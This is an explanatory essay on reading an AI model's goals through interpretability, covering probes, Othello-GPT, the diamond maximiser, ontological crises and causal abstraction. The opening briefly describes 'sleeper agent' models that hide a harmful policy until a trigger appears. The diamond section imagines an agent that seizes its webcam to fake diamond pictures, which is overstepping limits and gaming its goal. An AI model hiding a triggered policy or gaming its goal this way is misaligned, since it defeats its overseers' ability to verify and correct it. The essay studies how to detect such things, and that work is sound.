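# Translating an AI model's internal concepts into human terms in order to read its goals

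## Why a goal cannot be read until its terms are translated

Translating an AI model's internal concepts means working out which human concepts, if any, match the distinctions that a trained model uses in its computation. The problem belongs to both AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. It arises because engineers don't specify what a network learns. They choose a training method, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down what the intermediate quantities stand for.

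One reason to look inside a model is that its behaviour can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until the input contains a trigger, then follow a harmful policy. A behavioural test that never includes the trigger will miss that policy. A verifier, meaning the person or process trying to establish what a model's goal is, would do better to find the goal in the network itself. But a goal found there is expressed in the network's terms, and the verifier still has to learn what those terms refer to.

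### What is inside a model, and the tools for looking

A *world model* is the internal structure a system uses to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen. In reinforcement learning, the phrase usually means an explicit simulator that computes the next state from the present one. Interpretability researchers use a weaker definition. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) requires only that the hidden state of the process that produced the data can be reconstructed from the internal representation. Much of a world model consists of *latent variables*, quantities that the system does not observe directly but uses to explain or predict what it does observe. For example, a tree in front of a camera is a latent variable that explains the pixels in the video feed.

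An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. The small network discussed below has eight layers, each of which produces 512 numbers for every move in a game. If the network represents the current state of the game, it does so somewhere in those numbers.

An *internal concept* is a distinction that a model represents and uses in its computation, whether or not humans have a word for it. Single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, since one neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are fixed patterns across the whole activation that can be strongly or weakly present. Many concepts seem to take this form, though Barez and colleagues list quite a few counterexamples and treat the idea as an approximation.

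A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a human label from activations. The researcher collects many activations *h*, labels each one correctly, and fits a formula such as *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*, where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and *g* turns scores into probabilities. This probe is linear because it only takes weighted sums of the activation. A nonlinear probe replaces *W* with a small neural network. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may compute the label itself from other information in the activations. Careful experimenters therefore train the same probe on random labels, or on an untrained network, and compare the accuracies.

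A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few components, which researchers call features, from a large learned dictionary, *h ≈ Dz*. The columns of *D* are the features, and *z* lists how strongly each one is present. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖*h − Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. After training, a person looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "borzoi detector", or a language model writes the description, as in newer tools such as natural language autoencoders.

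An *intervention* deliberately changes a model's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. The usual form is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation, *h′ = h + αv*, and lets the computation continue. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on another. If adding a direction labelled "refusal" makes a chatbot turn down requests it would otherwise answer, the direction influences refusing. Adding it may also disturb other features, so a successful intervention is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour than that its label is right.

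### Finding a concept, saying what it refers to, reading a goal

These tools mostly locate internal concepts, meaning patterns in the activations that the model uses. Working out what a pattern refers to is a separate task that requires knowing which things in the world it covers, including things nobody has yet tested. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* adds that a concept may refer to nothing. For example, a person can have a concept of ghosts, and even care whether they are happy, without any ghosts existing.

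Reading a goal takes more than translating concepts, because a system represents many things it does not pursue. Another of Wentworth's essays, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, makes this distinction in its proposal for controlling an AI, which is to identify the internal concept that matches the intended target, identify the internal process that searches for plans, and then aim the process at the concept. Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" than picking an item from a list.

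### The Othello example

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given only a list of moves, such as "D3, E3", and trained to predict the next one. The training data contained no description of a board, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memory of past games could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did nearly as well.

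Li and colleagues then looked for the board by training a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, not far from the roughly 27% they got on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. The team concluded that the network represented the board in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". To support this, they altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 wrong predictions per position, against 2.68 without the edit, and the method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

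A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Steering the network also became simpler, because adding one direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more elaborate edits had.

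The network predicts moves for both sides in turn. As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. Recovering a disc's colour requires combining "mine or theirs" with whose turn it is, since a disc of mine is black when Black is to move and white when White is. A small neural network can compute the colour from those two facts, but a weighted sum cannot. The nonlinear probe was translating "mine or theirs" into colour, and the experimenters mistook that translation for a property of the representation.

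Even the 75% overstates what the linear probe found when it looked for black and white. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline that is given which player placed a disc on each square and ignores every later flip. Without using the network, it got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe in Garg's rerun. For "mine" and "theirs", the corresponding baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. The linear probe for colour had therefore given no evidence that the network tracked flips, although the network was tracking them.

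Nanda and colleagues call the danger here "projecting our preconceptions", and note that more than one vocabulary may be right. If a physics model contained a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravity uses. Both Othello vocabularies also passed the intervention test. The ambiguity did no harm there, because the researchers could compute the true board for any position and every player understands "mine". A verifier studying a large general-purpose model can't count on having a known true state to check against or concepts that people already understand.

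Li and colleagues also measured how much the network's preferred move depended on the represented state of each square. In the network trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many others mattered too, as one would expect of strategic play. They suggest that an experienced player might guess the first network's goal from these results. The player could do this only after someone had established that the numbers inside the network describe squares and discs.

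### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument runs as follows.

1. A system's goal is a function of variables in its own world model.
2. A verifier can judge outcomes only under human descriptions.
3. The variables come without labels.
4. A wrong labelling can pass the available tests.
5. So a verifier can locate a goal and still misread it.

Wentworth argues that the opening premise holds for humans. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer, and hardly at all about the light reaching their eyes. They also want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, regardless of what they come to believe about those strangers. The same applies to machines. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a system built to maximise the number of paperclips, which can't count paperclips until its world model includes them or something that stands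 in for them. (The next section works through a similar case with diamonds.) The main doubt is that a trained network may have no goal of this kind, only a collection of habits that don't all depend on one world model. Othello-GPT gives this doubt some support, because late in the game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board.

The premise about human descriptions is close to common sense. A verifier can approve or reject a plan when told that it will leave patients healthier or empty a bank account, but not when told only that it will raise component 4,117. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim describes machine and human vocabularies as different sets, and says that machines can represent some things that fall outside any language people understand. But people can learn new concepts, as the interpreters of Othello-GPT did,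 so the human vocabulary is not a fixed limit.

A model's internal variables are unlabelled because training rewards correct outputs and attaches no names to anything in between. A probe's labels come from the researcher's dataset, and a sparse autoencoder's come from whoever inspects its features. However, the structure of a world model may be enough to reveal what its variables represent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that models trained on Othello moves could be matched to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy without any supervised link between the two, and *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that world models in general will converge on parts that people would recognise.

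A wrong translation can pass its tests if they cover too few situations. Suppose a verifier finds the "mine" direction in Othello-GPT but checks it only in positions where Black is to move. The label "black" then fits every case. Intervention also supports the label, since pushing along the direction produces exactly the moves that would be legal if the disc turned black. But when White is to move, the label is wrong for every disc on the board, because "mine" now means white.

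Something similar has happened with real language models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and Garg re-examined their published scores. On one model, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 7% on statements that one number is smaller than another, where guessing gives 50%. "True" was therefore the wrong label for the direction that probe had found. The best reply comes from the same study, in which probes trained on both kinds of statement reached 97% on an unrelated set about Spanish–English translation. This suggests that more varied tests rule out wrong labels, perhaps until the remaining ones differ only in ways that don't matter.

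If the premises hold, a verifier can misread a system's goal even when it locates every representation correctly. For example, a relative of Othello-GPT might pick each move to increase the number of discs it represents as "mine". A verifier that mislabels "mine" as "black" could find the right direction, correctly observe that the system's choices push it upwards, and still report that the system is trying to fill the board with black discs. Such a misreading is harmless as long as both goals would lead to the same actions in the situations the system meets. In this example, they would lead to different moves when the system plays White.

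## The ontology identification problem

Ontology identification is the problem of locating what a goal refers to inside a world model whose structure nobody knew in advance. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, by contrast, knew to look for a board. An *ontology*, in the computer-science sense, is the set of objects and states that a model uses to describe its surroundings. A learning system can replace its ontology with a better one, and a goal written in terms of the old one may then refer to nothing.

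### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which asks how to specify a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given a computer of almost unlimited power. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The task doesn't require defining happiness or fairness first.

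The programmers may still not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or how the program represents it. The tutorial *ontology identification* calls the first problem an unknown territory and the second an unknown map, and predicts that the unknown map will cause trouble first. A program may reorganise its representations to save computation long before it discovers any new physics. Programmers who had located its "carbon" concept by showing it graphite and diamonds through a webcam would then have to locate it again.

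One way around the problem is to define the goal in terms of sensory input. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, tries this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its input. The programmers know that each program's output predicts the bits coming from the agent's webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program stands for, even if it contains a model of every atom in the world. So programmers who want diamonds can only ask for pictures of diamonds, and the agent can supply those by taking control of the webcam.

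The programmers could instead fix the format of the world model, so that every hypothesis the agent considers is a universe of classical atoms, each with a type number and a list of bonds. Carbon is type 6, and the goal counts type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. If the programmers knew only the physics of 1900, this agent, AIXI-atomic, would eventually find evidence of nuclei and electrons. Its simplest available explanation would be a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe containing that computer. Using today's physics instead would avoid this only if that physics is final. Allowing hypotheses with nuclei doesn't help if the goal function returns zero whenever it finds no type-6 objects, since the agent would then act only on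 the very unlikely hypotheses that still contain them.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed letting the agent learn its model first, then matching a specification of the goal to structures in that model. For carbon in diamond, the specification might describe an object with six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, linked to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But the programmers would have to guess how future models will represent carbon. A practical system also wouldn't track every atom, and if its model represented diamond only as a hard, clear material, nothing in the model would match the specification.

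Another option is to give the agent labelled photographs and define diamond as whatever causes them. But the causes of each photograph include the light, the stone, the pressure that formed the stone and the laws of physics. More varied photographs might single out the stone, although nobody has a rule that guarantees it. The agent could also ask its programmers when unsure, but it would first have to identify them in its own model. If it defines them partly in terms of carbon atoms, the discovery that breaks its goal also prevents it from identifying them.

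Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along. But carbon-14 has six protons and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon, because it treated atoms as having no parts. The choice hardly matters for diamonds, but Arbital compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who cares about people, and then learns that minds consist of parts, has to decide how much to care about a mind with only some of those parts, and physics and neuroscience can describe such a mind without settling that decision.

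A critic in the comments on the Arbital page argues that the problem arises only from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define, the critic says, that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. In the critic's view, whatever process taught a system what "programmer" refers to could teach it again after its model of physics changes. This objection has considerable force, since modern AI systems do learn their concepts from data. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suggests that fairly simple training could produce an AI that makes diamonds. *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* replies that training would more likely produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. If so, the designer doesn't have to write a definition, but the verifier still has to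 work out which of these related concepts the system learned.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces the classical one, the goal assigns no value to any state of the new model, so the agent can't plan until the goal is translated into the new model's terms.

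De Blanc's method starts with an old model *O₀*, which the programmers understand, and a utility function *U* that scores its states. It searches for a map *φ* from the states of a new model *O₁* to those of the old one, so that *U ∘ φ* scores the new states. The map can be probabilistic, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states.

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *Tˣ* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also uses a second map, *φ⁻¹*, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse. The two maps are good to the extent that

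*φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ*,  *φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ*,  *A₀φ ≈ A₁*,  *A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀*.

Under the first condition, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as the new model. The other conditions require the same in reverse and require observations to match. De Blanc adds up the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and has a computer adjust the maps until the total stops falling.

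In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map the search found was this one, in which each column shows how one new cell translates into old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
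|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the rest. Averaging those utilities down each column gives 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

The result is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would score 1 and the middle cell 0.503, but nothing in the original goal implies that the middle cell is half as good. The corridor is also symmetric, so the slight preference for old cell 2 over old cell 3 must come from the search. De Blanc reports several local optima and kept the best of ten runs. He says that translating a new state to the old model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell has only a 0.276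 probability of being recovered, lower than the probability of getting either neighbour.

A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose a box that nobody can ever open contains either a diamond or a piece of glass. The two possibilities produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. After translation, an agent that wanted the box to contain a diamond could want it to contain glass instead. This matters because people care about facts they will never observe.

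De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the old and new models are similar because both describe the same reality. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) interprets De Blanc's paper as showing roughly that small changes of ontology should lead to small changes in the goal, and says that most of the work on larger changes remains to be done. Going from atoms to quantum fields probably isn't a small change, unlike going from four cells to five.

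### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to reconcile two models of its own. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth considers an AI that is supposed to serve a person's values but whose model differs from the person's. Those values are functions of latent variables in the person's model, so Wentworth asks what, if anything, corresponds to those variables in the world or in the AI's model.

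If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. Learning from human judgements doesn't solve this problem, because people can only judge by their own estimates of what is happening. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear on the news but don't notice genocides that nobody reported. The AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Calling that conclusion wrong assumes that "genocide" refers to something beyond the person's estimate, and solving the problem would require specifying what that is.

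Wentworth thinks that many latent variables have a counterpart. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. In his later work on natural latents, he tries to turn this idea into a theorem. For concepts without a counterpart, such as ghosts, he would like a translation method that returns an error instead of a wrong answer.

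Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the problem, argues in the comments that no outside method should settle such cases. He says people often find that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about good and bad ways of adjusting, so the AI should learn those views. Wentworth agrees that the error cases need something like this, but still expects a general method to handle most concepts.

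### Pärnpuu's division of the problem

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have been treating several problems as one. Some involve a change of granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. The easiest of these have a bridge law, a rule connecting a term in one theory to a term in another, as when physicists identify heat with molecular motion. Bridge laws fail where many different arrangements can produce the same thing, as with pain, which occurs in both human and chimpanzee brains and in different states of the same brain. The hardest cases are theories whose concepts don't correspond at all. Newton and Einstein both predict the motions of the planets well, but they mean different things by "mass", and Pärnpuu thinks an agent would need to understand both theories to translate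 a goal from one to the other.

Other problems come from a change of context. An agent that serves a city's economy might learn astronomy and find that driving someone to work makes no difference on a cosmic scale, but it should ignore that wider context. A language program that has worked only with letters and then discovers punctuation should take the wider context into account. The cases differ in what the designer intended, and the level of detail needn't change in either. Social context raises a further difficulty, because people change the boundaries of concepts such as "person". How people talk and behave is good evidence about these concepts, but not about undiscovered physics. However, a machine that had learned "person" from a slave-owning society would also have learned that society's exclusions.

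The division helps explain why the diamond maximiser can look both easy and hopeless. It needs a bridge law to get from atoms to nuclei, and a decision about values to deal with carbon-14. Pärnpuu says that most real cases mix the categories, and he doesn't claim that they are fundamentally separate. He is inclined to think that a unified treatment will eventually be possible. His ranking assumes that someone understands both theories. If an AI developed a physics that no human knew, even a case with a simple bridge law would be hard for a verifier.

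### Putting a goal in and reading one out

Most of this work is written from the perspective of a designer, who starts with a human concept and wants the machine to pursue whatever corresponds to it. A verifier works in the opposite direction, starting with whatever the machine pursues and trying to describe it in human terms.

In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, one reader suggested that a very capable AI would know what people mean by their words, so the matching variables would already exist inside it. Wentworth replied that people still have to know which variables those are. The reader then proposed separating the problem of finding the right variables from that of getting the AI to care about them. An alien, for example, could understand human happiness perfectly and be indifferent to it. A verifier has to find out what the AI already pursues, but doesn't have to make it care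 about anything.

A verifier also has the advantage of being able to examine the model that actually resulted, whereas the designer of a diamond maximiser must write a goal that survives changes of ontology nobody has foreseen. Arbital warns, though, that programmers might have to inspect the model again after every change. A designer can also decide whether carbon-14 counts, while a verifier has to find out whether it counts for the machine, and there may be no answer yet if nothing in training depended on it.

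The difficulty of saying what a term refers to applies just as much to reading an AI's goals. A verifier who read AIXI-atomic's code would find a formula that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, as the designers intended. The verifier would understand every term and still fail to predict that the agent would neglect real diamonds in favour of a hypothetical universe outside our own.

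A machine's concept may also have no counterpart in the verifier's model, and de Blanc's corridor shows how a translation can hide this. Suppose the machine has the five-cell model and the verifier has the four-cell one. The verifier can use *φ⁻¹* to average the machine's utilities over the machine's cells that correspond to each of the verifier's cells. For a machine whose only goal is to stand in the middle cell, the result is 0, 0.270, 0.283 and 0, which looks like a mild preference for both interior cells. A machine that assigned utilities of 0.378 and 0.396 to the cells on either side of the middle, and 0 to the middle, would give the same four numbers. The verifier would describe the two goals identically, although one machine would go to the middle cell and the other would avoid it.

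## When a machine concept and a human concept are the same

We can call the verifier's translation in the corridor example wrong only if we have a standard for a right one. That standard requires an account of when a machine's concept and a human's concept are the same. Philosophers have asked the same question about the concepts of two people, or of speakers of two languages.

### Five criteria and four hard cases

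Let *m* be one of a machine's internal concepts and *h* a human concept. Any of these conditions might make them the same:

1. They apply to the same actual cases. For every thing that exists, *m* applies to it if and only if *h* does.
2. They apply to the same possible cases. The match also holds for everything that could have existed, in every situation that could have arisen.
3. They play the same role in inference. Some pairing of the machine's concepts with human ones matches *m* with *h*, and the machine moves from one concept to another exactly when a person would accept the paired inference.
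4. They respond alike to interventions. Setting *m* to a new value, running the machine and translating the result gives the same answer as setting *h* to the translated value and working out the consequences in a human account of the task.
5. They stand in the same causal relation to the same things. The same kind of thing causes both concepts to be used, in whatever way a concept's causes give it its reference.

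Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) gives the standard example against relying on actual cases to decide whether two concepts are the same. Perhaps every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then apply to the same animals but differ in meaning, and a probe trained on real animals would be equally accurate under either label. Possible cases distinguish the concepts, since an engineered animal could have a heart and a filtering machine instead of a kidney. The concepts also support different inferences, because hearts pump blood and kidneys clean it.

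Quine doubted that sameness of meaning can be explained in terms of possibility. One test for synonyms is to replace one with the other in every sentence and see whether any true sentence becomes false. This works if the language contains the word "necessarily", because "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" becomes false when "kidney" replaces the last word. But Quine objected that anyone who understands "necessarily" in the required sense must already know which sentences are true because of their meaning. A verifier faces a practical version of this problem, because someone must decide which hypothetical situations count before testing them.

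Quine also described a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist to engineers who want to know what a machine's states stand for. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in a certain posture. More sightings can rule out several of these, but they can't rule out "undetached rabbit part", because such parts are present exactly when a rabbit is. The linguist could point to an ear and then a tail and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But the linguist also has to translate the word for "same", and if it means "part of the same rabbit as", a yes would fit "undetached rabbit part" too. Whether two words play the same role in inference therefore depends on how the other words are translated. For most goals this ambiguity is harmless, since anything that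 protects rabbits also protects their parts.

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment is a problem for any criterion that looks only inside the system. Twin Earth resembles Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth drew the same inferences and reacted identically to everything. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids the speakers had encountered. The same could happen with two copies of one network if one ran a real power station and the other a simulated one. An activation pattern that tracks core temperature would refer to hot metal in the first case and to a number in a computer's memory in the second. A verifier could not tell from the weights which copy they were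 examining.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that language models have a machine-specific kind of reference even though they perceive nothing. One of its examples is a model component that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and takes part in the model's computation. The component is good evidence that the model has a stable concept and uses it. The Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that this evidence doesn't establish what the concept refers to, because a model trained on identical text about a twin bridge would have the same component.

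The last hard case comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. "Quus" is a function that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now says that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic claims that this person always meant quus by "plus" and should have said 5, since every sum they had done before fits both functions. Even if the person was always disposed to say 125, Kripke argues that dispositions don't settle what they meant, because nobody has dispositions about numbers too long to read and people are also disposed to make mistakes. A verifier can ask a network for 68 plus 57, but faces the same problem with larger numbers. If the network adds correctly up to twelve digits and fails at thirteen, it may be representing addition and making errors, or representing a different function without error.

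These criteria also differ in how easy they are to check. To compare actual cases, a verifier needs only a sample and someone who knows the true labels. For possible cases, the verifier can make up strange inputs and feed them to the network, but can't try them all. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that even a ten-by-ten image of black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions, which is too many to test. To compare roles in inference, the verifier must already have translated the neighbouring concepts. Establishing causal relations requires knowing where the training data and sensor readings came from. Interventions require only the network and a human account of the task, and a researcher can automate thousands of them.

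### The disjunction problem

Suppose an image model has an internal state that becomes active when a dog is in view. At dusk, foxes activate it too. Most people would say the state means "dog" and the model mistakes some foxes for dogs. But the state's activity matches "dog or fox at dusk" perfectly, and on that reading the model makes no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that it shows correlation can't determine what a state represents. The state also correlates with everything on the causal path from the dog, including the reflected light and the image on the camera's sensor.

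The problem can arise without error. *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of dogs. That person has no false belief, yet nobody would say that their concept means "dog or question about Fido".

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the Asymmetric Dependency Theory, is that foxes activate the state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would activate it even if foxes didn't. One could look for a similar asymmetry in a network by training away its response to dogs and checking whether its response to foxes also disappears, then trying the reverse. But the result might reflect the retraining method more than the original concept.

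Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of indicating. The usual objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this view he has no thoughts about anything. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and design can also give a state its function. On his version, Swampman's states would begin to represent things as he learned from successes and failures.

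Shea's version suits neural networks because engineers can record their training history. If the people who labelled the training photographs recognised the foxes, training penalised the model for responding to them, and the state has the function of indicating dogs. If the labellers worked from dim photographs and called those foxes dogs, training rewarded the model for responding to dogs and to foxes at dusk, which supports the disjunctive reading. The labellers meant "dog" in both cases, so a verifier who relied on their intentions would get the second case wrong.

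Landau and Keren add that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes test for the information and interventions test whether the system uses it, but the possibility of error is harder to establish. If a network follows some algorithm on every input but one, a slightly more complicated algorithm will describe it perfectly, with no errors. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can say the network erred only if we prefer the simpler description, even though it is less accurate.

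### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes the interventional criterion precise. It treats both the network and the human account of the task as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule, usually with a fixed value.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Two triangles and two stars should get a "yes", as should a triangle with a square and a star with a circle. Two triangles and a star with a circle should get a "no". A natural algorithm computes *B₁*, whether the first pair matches, and *B₂*, whether the second does, then answers "yes" if *B₁ = B₂*.

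They also describe a small network, with weights chosen by hand, that does the task when each object is a number. Its first layer computes

*H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)* and *H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)*,

along with two similar quantities for the second pair. If the first two inputs match, *H₁* and *H₂* are both zero. Otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The proposed translation is therefore that *H₁ = H₂* means "the first pair matches".

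We can test the translation by giving the network the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches. The network answers "no". We then run it again on the same input, but set *H₁* and *H₂* to 0, the value each takes on a different input whose first pair does match. According to the algorithm, changing *B₁* to "match" should change the answer to "yes", and the network's answer does change. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention. A translation's *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such replacements after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

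The general condition is

*τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))*.

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the human algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network and *ω(i)* is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The map *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this condition doesn't specify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A *constructive* abstraction therefore also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

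Trained networks rarely satisfy the stricter definition, because they spread information over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the pairs task found no suitable groups of neurons, but did find the algorithm's variables after rotating the activations. Researchers therefore allow an *alignment map* *φ*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They compute *φ(h)*, replace some of its coordinates, apply *φ⁻¹* to get back to ordinary activations, and let the network continue. They usually find *φ* by training it to raise the interchange-intervention accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several maps may work. The definition also does not require *φ* to be a rotation or any other simple function.

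### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if *φ* can be any reversible function of each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
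- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly on every input.

Most of the theorem's assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct. The last assumption limits the result because it requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs. The theorem doesn't let a researcher find a sorting program in a network that adds, but if there are ten ways to add, it lets them find all ten in that network. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some input could have produced, as most experiments do.

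The proof works because *φ* can perform the algorithm's computation. Each layer retains enough information to identify the input, so *φ* can calculate any variable of the algorithm and write it into a chosen coordinate. When the experimenter changes that coordinate, *φ⁻¹* can select an activation that makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce each output.

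Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the pairs task. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The team attributes this to the maps still being too weak.

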